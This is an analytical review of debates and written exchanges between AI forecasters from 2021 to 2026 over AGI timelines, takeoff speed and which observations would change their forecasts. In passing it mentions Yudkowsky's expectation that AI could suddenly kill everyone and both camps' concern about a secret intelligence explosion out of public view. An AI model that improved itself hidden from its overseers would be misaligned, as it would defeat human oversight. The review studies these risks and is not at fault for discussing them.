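The clearest crux came from a hypothetical test. Suppose developers train an AI to learn new video games, using only platformers, adventure games and visual novels, and it then plays a first-person shooter decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially toward the shorter timelines.

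Habryka had assumed that Cotra expected AI to reach this level of transfer within a few years, and very likely within ten. He was surprised that she leaned slightly against it. She thought AI could speed up AI research without it, because companies would train their systems on exactly the work they wanted done. She and Erdil therefore made much the same prediction about transfer but drew different conclusions from it.

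Before the three left, Habryka wrote a summary that they all gave a thumbs-up. According to it, Erdil and Cotra did not expect transfer to improve massively over the next few years. Erdil thought this was one of the main reasons AI would not speed up research and the economy very much, and he would move closer to Cotra's timelines if he turned out to be wrong. Cotra and Kokotajlo both thought the most likely future had AI like her grizzly bears, at least as good as people at engineering but worse at transfer. Kokotajlo expected such systems to speed up research massively and soon, while Cotra expected their weaknesses to cause many small problems, so that companies might need bigger models or more practical work. She would move toward Kokotajlo's dates if she saw extreme transfer.

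Kokotajlo did not consider transfer a crux for himself, according to the same summary. The overview that Habryka placed at the top of the published dialogue states instead that all three participants would move substantially toward shorter timelines if AI got much better at transfer. That overview is less careful than the summary, which the participants approved and which is safer to rely on.

It left out the disagreement Erdil had named first, about how much to trust arguments with extreme conclusions, and recorded only that they had discussed Hofstadter's law "for a bit". It also gave no estimate of how much of the difference in dates each crux explained. Habryka thought the points raised between Cotra and Kokotajlo probably explained some of the gap between their timelines but not most of it. The three also had no agreed test for their main remaining question, whether an AI that is excellent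 at engineering but poor at learning anything new can make research several times faster. In the time they had left, they estimated how each stage of an imagined path to AGI would change their forecasts, but they found the stages too vague to be sure they were all picturing the same events.

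## An exercise that asked which events would change each forecast

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage story that begins with a model better than GPT-4 in early 2024 and ends with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He asked the others what probability they would give "AGI by 2027" at each stage if events followed the story. His starting answer was 50%, which matches his median of late 2027, so he presumably meant by the end of that year.

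FRI had asked its participants similar questions that spring, but about separate events. Kokotajlo's stages are sequential, so each answer assumes all the earlier stages happened on time.

| Stage | Date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Late 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Q1 2024 | A lab releases a better model than GPT-4, which can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
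| 2 | Q3 2024 | The lab trains it as an assistant that works in the background, and it is as big a hit as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Q1 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Q3 2025 | A model keeps learning from its customers' tasks, millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
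| 5 | Q1 2026 | The next model refuses to help the public with AI research but, according to leaks, does nearly all of it inside the company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### How strongly each stage counted as evidence

In percentage points, stage 4 moves Cotra most (25 points) and Erdil least (15). In odds, it takes Cotra from 1:1 to 3:1, a factor of three. This means she considers stage 4 three times as likely to happen on schedule if AGI is coming by 2027 as if it isn't. The same calculation for everyone gives these factors:

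| Odds multiplied by | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Stage 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Stage 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Stage 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Stages 1 to 4 together | 9.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Stage 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

Stage 6 has no factor because AGI has arrived by then.

Up to stage 4, all three would have interpreted the evidence similarly. At each stage, the largest factor is at most 1.6 times the smallest, and everyone treats stage 4 as the strongest evidence so far. Their starting probabilities matter much more. If Erdil had started from Kokotajlo's 50% and kept his own factors, he would have reached 87% by stage 4, close to Kokotajlo's 90%. If Kokotajlo had started from Erdil's 6%, he would have reached only 36%.

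As a result, the first four stages would have widened the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil from 44 percentage points to 60, and Kokotajlo's odds would have gone from 16 times Erdil's to 21 times. The gap between Cotra and Erdil would also have grown, from 14 points to 45.

The similar factors may partly reflect imitation, since Kokotajlo posted his numbers along with the scenario and Cotra waited for Erdil to answer before giving hers. But Cotra explained that her changes were spread so evenly because the whole story seemed plausible to her, and she was mostly unsure whether each stage would take bigger models or more practical work than Kokotajlo had allowed for.

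### Erdil's jump at stage 5

Erdil was the most doubtful of the three, but stage 5 would have raised his forecast above Cotra's. The factor of 44 is sensitive to rounding, since an answer of 90% would have made it 21 and 98% would have made it 114. Even 21 is far larger than the other factors in the table, so Erdil seemed to have named a single event that would settle the question for him.

Cotra was surprised, because she thought someone who expected AGI to take several decades should expect it to take perhaps another ten years even after AI had started speeding up research. Erdil replied that the key sentence for him was "it's basically doing all the work by itself". He had taken this to mean that AI did almost everything involved in running an AI lab, and he found it hard to imagine that happening before AGI.

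Cotra had understood the sentence to cover only machine-learning research, with AI staff and human managers. She didn't think AI that could do this would necessarily be able to do everything else. Erdil said that on her reading he would be far below 95%, and that stage 5 might raise his forecast only slightly or not at all. His factor would then fall from 44 to near 1.

Kokotajlo's text fits Cotra's reading better, because the sentence before the disputed one is about machine-learning research and the people in the story still make suggestions. Erdil's 95% therefore reflects what he counted as AGI more than how quickly he thought automated research would produce it. His second answer is more useful. If AI automated research but could not do the lab's other work, Kokotajlo and Cotra would roughly double their odds, while Erdil would hardly change his.

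The meaning of "AGI" was also unclear, so the three may have been giving probabilities for different events. The dialogue had begun with a fairly precise milestone, the ability to replace 99% of remote jobs, but in stage 6 Kokotajlo let everyone use their favorite definition. Cotra and Erdil had both just said they found the term unhelpful. Erdil expected AI to meet some definitions but not others, for example by passing as human in casual conversation while being unable to do an ordinary job. Cotra associated the term with a humanlike ability to apply old skills to new situations, which she expected only after less general AI had already transformed the world.

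### Vague stages and missing questions

The participants noticed these problems at the time. Habryka warned that the ambiguity of the early stages would make it hard for Erdil to give probabilities. Erdil gave his numbers for his "best interpretation" of each stage and added that it would be difficult to decide later whether the stages had happened. Kokotajlo agreed but still thought the exercise worthwhile. He had written the scenario in a hurry and asked for help making it more precise.

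Stage 3 left out how the model had learned to play new games on the first try. Cotra pointed out that someone with Erdil's views should want to know this. If the model had trained on many similar games, its success would be weak evidence of transfer, which was Erdil's clearest crux. Erdil had assumed that the games were similar, which helps to explain why his factor for that stage was only 1.3.

Kokotajlo also didn't ask what anyone would think if a stage came late or never came. When the participants returned to the dialogue in its comments in early 2025, Cotra said she had expected to be using an AI assistant by then to book flights and do simple shopping, much like the one in stage 2. She argued that if the arrival of such assistants in 2024 would have been evidence for short timelines, their absence had to be at least some evidence for longer ones.

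She thought Kokotajlo gave this argument almost no weight. He replied that even in 2021 he had expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. That view can be consistent with his factor of 1.9 for stage 2, even though the factor is larger than Cotra's. Suppose he thought stage 2 had a 20% chance of happening on time if AGI was coming by 2027, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Its arrival would double his odds, but its absence would lower them by only 11% (0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89). The exercise needed both questions because an event's arrival can be much stronger evidence than its absence.

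### Which stage AI had reached by 2026

Some readers treated the scenario as Kokotajlo's forecast. One wrote in early 2025 that it had been somewhat too optimistic about 2024. Kokotajlo answered that the scenario had been a thought experiment meant to find out what evidence would change people's minds, and that his median for AGI had been 2027, about a year later than in the story.

In 2026, before the last quarter, he returned to the thread and wrote that AI was "roughly at stage 4", a few months behind the scenario. His main reservation was that models did not yet have true continual learning, meaning they didn't learn from their work as they did it. But companies were updating them with more training about once a month, and he thought the rest of the description was basically right.

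Another commenter doubted that training on customers' tasks explained much of the recent progress. The commenter thought programmers were treating AI as a coworker but was less sure that other people were. The commenter also pointed out that if stage 4 had arrived, the participants' 2023 answers implied a 90%, 75% and 30% chance of AGI within about two and a half years. All three now seemed to give lower probabilities, although other evidence could have partly offset the effect of reaching stage 4.

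Kokotajlo's published forecasts support this. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave his median for an "automated coder" as mid-2028, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. If AGI can't arrive before such a coder does, that forecast implies at most a 50% chance of AGI within about two years, far below 90%.

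Erdil could no longer remember how he had interpreted stage 4. Because he didn't believe there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years, he concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive than what had happened. This reasoning is risky, because anyone whose forecast hasn't changed could use it to decide that the event they named never occurred. But Erdil had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge, and he now admitted that his median predictions had consistently underestimated the rate of progress.

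He also had a separate reason to doubt that he should be at 30%. The world of 2026 seemed to him like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, and he thought a move from 6% to 30% required a world above the 90th. Such a move requires a surprise because, if he had given stages 1 to 4 more than a 20% chance of happening on time, those worlds alone would have put his forecast of AGI by 2027 above 6% (0.20 × 30% = 6%). By the same reasoning, Cotra can't have given the four stages more than a 27% chance, or Kokotajlo more than 56%.

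Kokotajlo then conceded that stage 3 was arguably a better description, though he thought AI was closer to stage 4. One commenter suggested multiplying all the waiting times in the scenario by 1.7. That would put stage 2 in the second quarter of 2025, stage 3 in the fourth quarter of 2025, stage 4 in the fourth quarter of 2026, stage 5 around September 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2028. This schedule is close to what Kokotajlo actually expected in 2023, when he thought superintelligence would follow AGI within a year.

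Such a delay also means that the forecasters' 2023 probabilities can't be carried over unchanged. In the scenario, stage 4 came more than two years before the end of 2027. If it arrives in late 2026, only about one year will be left.

By November 2026, Kokotajlo and several colleagues thought something close to Cotra's version of stage 5 was near. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a company would probably be able to replace even the world's best human AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied on METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the forecast came true, Erdil's two answers about stage 5 would imply very different reactions.

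### Repeating the exercise

Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a more concrete test over dinner. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't write the code himself. By his account, he expected to be able to carry out most of them within four years, using AI assistants in place of engineers, while Erdil thought this probably wouldn't be possible within 15. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's. Unlike the six stages, this test specifies what each person should conclude from either result, though they could still disagree about what counts as "most" of the experiments.

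Kokotajlo also tried the scenario on a reader who doubted that AI would soon manage week-long software projects. The reader thought AI lacked long-term memory and the ability to explore a problem by trial and error. Kokotajlo guessed that stage 2 would change this person's forecast most, because a working method for training agents would show that both obstacles were being overcome.

At the end of the dialogue, Habryka proposed a more balanced version in which several people would each write a sequence of events and the others would say how they would react to each one. By early 2025, Kokotajlo and others had run similar exercises several times. He reported that participants found them valuable, but got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion, so later runs focused mostly on the writing.

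Writing a scenario would help because forecasters would have to decide what AI will be able to do in the years before their median, which they can avoid when they only name a year. In the dialogue, Erdil's description of his median world covered only about the first ten of the 40 years he expected to wait. However, the method suits narrow forecasts better than wide ones. Erdil had warned that he was too uncertain for his median world to represent the range of futures he thought plausible.

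The change also removed much of what had made the 2023 exercise informative. Separate scenarios show what each person expects, but not how they would react if someone else's scenario came true. In 2023, those reactions had shown how similarly Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would interpret the same events. The reader who had asked Kokotajlo about the later runs wasn't sure how much anyone had changed their mind in them, and Kokotajlo's reply didn't mention any such changes.

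## Other written exchanges, from 2021 to 2026

In other written exchanges, people argued about what the years before AGI would look like and gave few dates or none, whereas Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had argued about dates. They disagreed about whether there would be obvious warning signs, and whether AI would have to learn most jobs slowly, by doing them in the real world.

### Gradual or abrupt progress

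Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in a chatroom, with breaks, from September to late November 2021. Both had worked for years on making advanced AI safe, Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and Christiano partly at OpenAI. Cotra and several other researchers joined in. MIRI (2021) posted the log of their first session on 22 November. It left the logs almost unedited to give readers an unfiltered view of the arguments.

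In his Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recalls an earlier debate over the same dispute. Thousands of blog readers followed it in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano had proposed a test for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that was normal at the time. He reasoned that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, and that somebody would already be making a lot of money from the weaker one. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it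 would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world.

Yudkowsky, replying to the essay almost line by line, expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that a system with 95% of a later system's technology often has far less than 10% of its impact. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average but grows explosively at 1.001. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from boosting the economy much. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it.

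Yudkowsky's main example was that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but don't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that humans still prove that a small change in design can bring many new abilities at once. The example shows that such a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether companies competing for customers would skip the intermediate stages.

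The answer determines what forecasters can learn about timelines from the present. If Christiano is right, a few years of extraordinary growth should come before the most dramatic changes, so an ordinary economy is evidence that those changes are still some way off. If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters can learn almost nothing from an ordinary economy about how close AGI is, and they can't get a reliable date by extending trends either.

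Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which view implied that AI would matter sooner. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact earlier, which follows if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later too, so in 2021 they expected AI's big effects later. He asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if that meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing the sun's energy, in 2025, so his belief in gradual progress committed him to ruling out the earliest dates.

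A week later, Cotra joined the two men for a second round and helped them state their disagreement more precisely. Both accepted that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed for this would halve each year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take 13 halvings, or 13 years, and the slower system would have finished long before then. He therefore saw "no way" that the two-hour version would happen first. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity directly to a short period once AI crossed a threshold. Christiano thought this was probably their main disagreement.

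Christiano revised one figure during the debate. He thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how sudden DeepMind's success at the board game Go had been, and first estimated that its program AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the previous trend. Then he recalculated using Elo points, which measure playing strength. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so the field had made 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and other distortions, he settled on ten years ahead of the trend and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". The revision didn't change his view of AGI, because few people had worked on Go and he expected enormous investment in AGI.

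### The search for a bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events would take people like him by surprise without making predictions of his own. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, language model revenue or anything else Yudkowsky chose. They spent hours on this in the two sessions without agreeing on a bet.

Part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending current trends. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days", Yudkowsky said. He expected some trends to break sharply upward but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked Go in 2015. He would have liked to make a cheap bet on a whole portfolio of trends breaking. Cotra suggested betting on six benchmarks instead of one, but Yudkowsky still wanted to know first that Christiano's forecasts would differ from his own.

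Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Revenue was also a poor way to detect sudden improvements, because programmers take time to adopt a tool and competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product.

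Other proposed bets could pay out for only one of them. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky was willing to count that in Christiano's favor, but Yudkowsky could win only if the catastrophe came first, when nobody would be left to pay him. A strict Turing test was also unsuitable, because neither expected AI to pass one until after the events they were arguing about had begun.

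Christiano made one forecast against the market. He doubted that Nvidia could keep its enormous markup, and predicted that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became one of the world's most valuable companies. Yudkowsky had declined to predict the opposite, so he can't take credit for the outcome.

At the end of the first session, Christiano said his main update was about Yudkowsky's position, not about AI. He had learned that Yudkowsky didn't expect an unknown company to earn a lot of money from a new model, even one that could end the world, because regulation and general sluggishness would prevent it. This meant they couldn't use money to compare their predictions. Christiano also argued that if their methods gave the same answers about everything before the end, neither could claim the better track record. That is correct, but methods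 that agree for years can still differ in how well they predict an unprecedented final step.

After failing to agree on a bet, Yudkowsky and Christiano listed signs that would suggest whose view was right. Yudkowsky would start to suspect that Christiano was right if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, or if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself. Christiano would suspect that Yudkowsky was right if AI looked very smart but added little value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if performance suddenly improved much faster than model size would predict. These signs are more useful than the failed bets because they can appear well before AGI, although people could easily disagree about whether AI "looks smart" or adds "little value".

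They also disagreed about how much further existing designs could go. Christiano expected GPT-5 to be capable of runaway self-improvement if someone asked it to, but only slowly. Yudkowsky thought GPT models lacked a deep core of generality and would need a large architectural change. They tried to define "large" by having Yudkowsky rate possible changes, but by his ratings the field was already making more than one large change a year, so this didn't separate their predictions either. Yudkowsky was running out of energy, and they stopped.

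In their closing conversation, Yudkowsky first pointed to "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he suggested that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from very little play, might refute that view for the part of AI research closest to AGI. The discussions eventually led to a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, recorded in *imo challenge bet with eliezer*.

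Neither man gave a median date for AGI in the two main sessions. At one point Cotra said Yudkowsky put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at more than two-thirds, but after the log was published, Yudkowsky pointed out that he had never predicted this. Without dates from before and after the debate, nobody can tell whether it changed their timelines.

### Whether the real world sets a speed limit

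In April 2025, Cotra looked for observable differences again, this time with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had just set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which also changed the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan discussed one of the main reasons for expecting slow change. They gave no dates or probabilities.

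The argument starts with the many unusual situations that a system for driving cars or booking travel has to handle. Its developers find most of these only when it fails under real conditions. They have to wait for enough failures to learn from, and many people don't want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan thought AI could learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers wouldn't always have to write special code for each one. But it could often learn this only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which limits how fast it can improve.

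He added that the harm mistakes cause matters as well as the supply of data. A flawed report from an AI research assistant does little harm because someone can check it, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. This helped explain why AI research tools were more useful than AI shoppers in 2025.

Cotra replied that AI might not need to learn each job by doing it. Companies could train it on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and it might transfer those skills to messier work. In her hypothetical example, ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer or engineer from ten million to 10,000. A company able to collect 10,000 examples a month would then need one month instead of 83 years.

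Cotra also explained unreliable agents differently. Where Narayanan spoke of a gap between capability and reliability, she thought AI still lacked one or two key capabilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once AI could do these as well as people, it might become reliable without years of collecting examples of failures.

Transfer was the clearest crux in the 2023 dialogue. Cotra leaned slightly against AI getting very good at it within a few years, but thought AI could speed up research anyway. In 2025 she said companies seemed to be aiming for transfer and might succeed. She didn't say how likely that was, so she may not have changed her mind.

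Narayanan was unusually willing to say what would change his. He accepted three tests that Cotra proposed and added the second one below himself:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- Developers create a real-world skill mostly in the lab, such as driving a car or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
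- In 2025 or 2026, a general assistant can send emails and book flights well enough, straight out of the box, that he would want to use it.
- Records from inside AI companies show AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

He said the first would be "super convincing" and the last would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. These tests can give a result before AGI arrives, as Christiano had wanted from Yudkowsky. But Narayanan thought forecasters focus too much on narrow yes-or-no questions. He preferred to collect many indicators and have people judge which worldview fits them better.

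Cotra did not set comparable tests for herself. She said skill transfer should distinguish their worldviews, so models' continued failure at it ought to count against hers, but she didn't say how much failure or by when. She had looked for a good way to measure transfer and found none, partly because outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on. Someone had tested whether a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook, but neither of them was satisfied with this because the model never became fluent.

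Narayanan and Cotra disagreed most about where to look for the effects of AI. Narayanan focused on how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, including the most cautious hospitals and law firms. Cotra focused on where explosive change could happen first, which might be inside an AI company that used AI mainly to improve AI. She thought that could take just a few years. Narayanan predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. Both could be right about the part they described, and a single date for AGI would not show this difference.

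Cotra and Narayanan agreed that AI companies should have to reveal more about how they use their own systems. Cotra thought this would show whether the sudden change she feared was under way. Narayanan thought such a change was unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment, but he wanted to know if he was wrong.

### The joint essay of November 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay appeared in the same month as "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both pieces had far more readers than their authors expected, and people treated them as the two opposing positions.

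In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, where they spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the participants strongly disagreed. To everyone's surprise, they didn't find any. Carlini then brought the two camps together and, from conversations with them, wrote a first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The group hoped the paper would help readers understand their disagreements and encourage lawmakers to pass measures that make sense on either timeline.

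They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Five of their eleven points of agreement were about what to expect from AI.

| Both camps agree | They still dispute |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI will spread gradually and people will move to other tasks | How long that period will last |
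| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | Whether a lab could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How close that would bring AI to doing the jobs themselves |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks like booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year | Whether such faults will probably disappear within ten years or last much longer |
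| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

The other six points were mostly about policy. The two camps agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that society shouldn't rely on it as the only defense. They agreed that AI must not control critical systems, that developers should accept outside audits and publish safety information, and that governments need more technical expertise. Both thought that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be dangerous. However, the "AI 2027" camp thought other safeguards would fail against superhuman AI if alignment remained unsolved, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on them.

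Several of the forecasts are weaker than they look. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All three had moved their medians later since April because of events and changes to their model. They wrote that they "barely" agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of arriving by then and someone who gives it 1% could both agree with that statement, although their odds differ by a factor of about 66. Saying that AI "may" fail to book a flight commits people to even less. Given how they defined strong AGI, it could hardly be a normal technology.

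In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. This is the closest they came to giving a timeline, and it is decades longer than their co-authors' timelines.

A reader commenting on the essay at Asterisk asked what observation in the next two or three years would most change each camp's forecast, such as an AI that could handle complicated travel bookings after seeing ten examples instead of 10,000. The essay included no such test, but the two camps said they were working together on ways to tell early which future was coming.

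### The restatement of November 2026

A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization and restated the "normal technology" position. They sorted views on AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics see only the power, while others use the obstacles to defend existing institutions from change. The three placed themselves in the smaller group that takes both seriously.

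Kapoor and colleagues gave medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. They accepted the reply but also wanted to ask how trials could be made faster. Kapoor and colleagues called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that the speed of human and organizational change would limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress would.

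Kapoor and Narayanan also gave more attention to AI automating AI research. In the joint essay, they had quoted their earlier explanation for not discussing it much, which was that better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the lab. They had added that they were more likely to be wrong if such automation happened. By November 2026, measuring progress toward it was the first item on their research agenda. They saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

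The three seem to have changed their emphasis more than their forecast. They gave no date and kept their main claim about obstacles. The rejected papers show what agents could not do in 2026, but not how long that will last. The three plan to repeat the test with better models, and it could become the near-term test that the 2025 workshop failed to find. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in the same month that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If expert reviewers are still rejecting agents' papers at the end of 2027, that forecast will look too early.

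### Agreement in debates and in joint writing

The joint essay contains far more agreement than either debate, partly because five people with opposing views rewrote it until all of them accepted the text. Claims they couldn't agree on appear only as the views of one camp. They also already agreed on near-term forecasts before anyone wrote a draft, as they had found out at the workshop in July.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had found much the same thing in 2021. They disagreed profoundly about how AI would end up, but expected similar things in the next few years. They saw this as a failure because they wanted a bet, whereas the workshop participants wrote an essay about it. Cotra and Narayanan had agreed on transparency in an ordinary conversation seven months before it became one of the essay's eleven points.

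When the two camps wrote separately, they focused on their disagreements. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including slow adoption and strict speed limits on progress. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explained why it was hard to find a "middle ground" with "AI 2027". All of those disputes remained in the joint essay, alongside the points of agreement.

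These exchanges involved different people and subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the format. But they suggest that joint writing mostly reveals agreement on less disputed points. It also led Kapoor and Narayanan to state what outcome would refute them, which is harder to get from opponents who are trying to win. That outcome is the arrival of strong AGI, so the test, like Yudkowsky's bets about the end of the world, would be resolved too late to be useful. The observations Narayanan named in his conversation with Cotra would provide an earlier test.

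## Epoch AI's podcast debates between its own researchers

People who work together and use the same data can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In an episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* podcast released on 28 March 2025, two of the group's researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued about their timelines for about four hours. The debate had no moderator, scoring or agreed list of questions.

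Erdil and Barnett knew each other's positions from forecasting exercises inside Epoch, where Erdil usually expected the slowest progress and Barnett close to the fastest. Barnett said that even the faster view was cautious by San Francisco standards. Erdil's timeline was about three times as long as Barnett's, which was about three times as long as that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei was talking about AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027.

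Erdil and Barnett began with their median estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, which were about 35 years away for Erdil and 10 to 15 for Barnett. Barnett distinguished between when AI can do the work and when the economy responds. Erdil expected 5% growth about five years after AI could do all remote work. Barnett expected it at roughly the same time as the capability, and had serious doubts only about growth above 30%. Nearly all of the 20-odd years between their medians therefore came from disagreement about when AI would be able to do the work.

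### Whether to update all the way

Erdil had shortened his median for remote work from 40 years to 30 since the 2023 dialogue, mostly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He had assumed that growth would slow as the companies got bigger, but he now expected OpenAI to bring in about $12 billion in 2025, roughly triple its 2024 revenue. The company's forecast of $100 billion for 2029 no longer looked implausible to him.

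Barnett asked whether Erdil had significantly lengthened his timelines at any point in the previous three years. Barnett argued that if all of Erdil's revisions had been toward shorter timelines, the next one was predictable, and he should "update all the way" now by adopting Barnett's timelines, or even Kokotajlo's.

The rule that FRI used to check its participants' answers implies that someone who gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, and is sure they will say 30% next year, should say 30% today. But a few moves in one direction don't prove that a forecaster is breaking the rule. If each move is equally likely to be up or down, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time.

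Erdil gave much the same answer, saying he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away. Barnett's early guess had been late in the 21st century, and the two wondered whether they had started with different forecasts and reacted to the evidence in the same way. If so, the challenge applied to Barnett as well, and accepting it would have meant moving his forecast toward Amodei's. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster has been reacting too little to the evidence, but it doesn't show how much further the forecast should move.

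Later in the conversation, Erdil gave a better answer, though he didn't present it as one. He said OpenAI's new model, GPT-4.5, was bigger, more expensive and less impressive than he had expected, which he considered a modest reason to lengthen his timeline.

### Why skills that everyone has may be the hardest to automate

AI's progress in mathematics had affected Erdil's forecast much less than revenue had, because of Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained the paradox by arguing that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

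Erdil (2024) gives a fuller version in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one, so genes can only determine the brain's structure and how it learns. Erdil estimated that a brain uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations to learn what a 30-year-old knows. The leading AI models already train with at least as much computation and far more data. He reasoned that if people are still better at some tasks, their brains must have better algorithms for them. Evolution is most likely to have found such algorithms for old skills that have strongly affected survival.

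He then added an inference that Moravec had not spelled out. Strong selection leaves little variation, so if nearly everyone is about equally good at something, evolution has probably optimized it heavily, and engineers should expect trouble matching it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's, for example, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. People mistakenly judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else.

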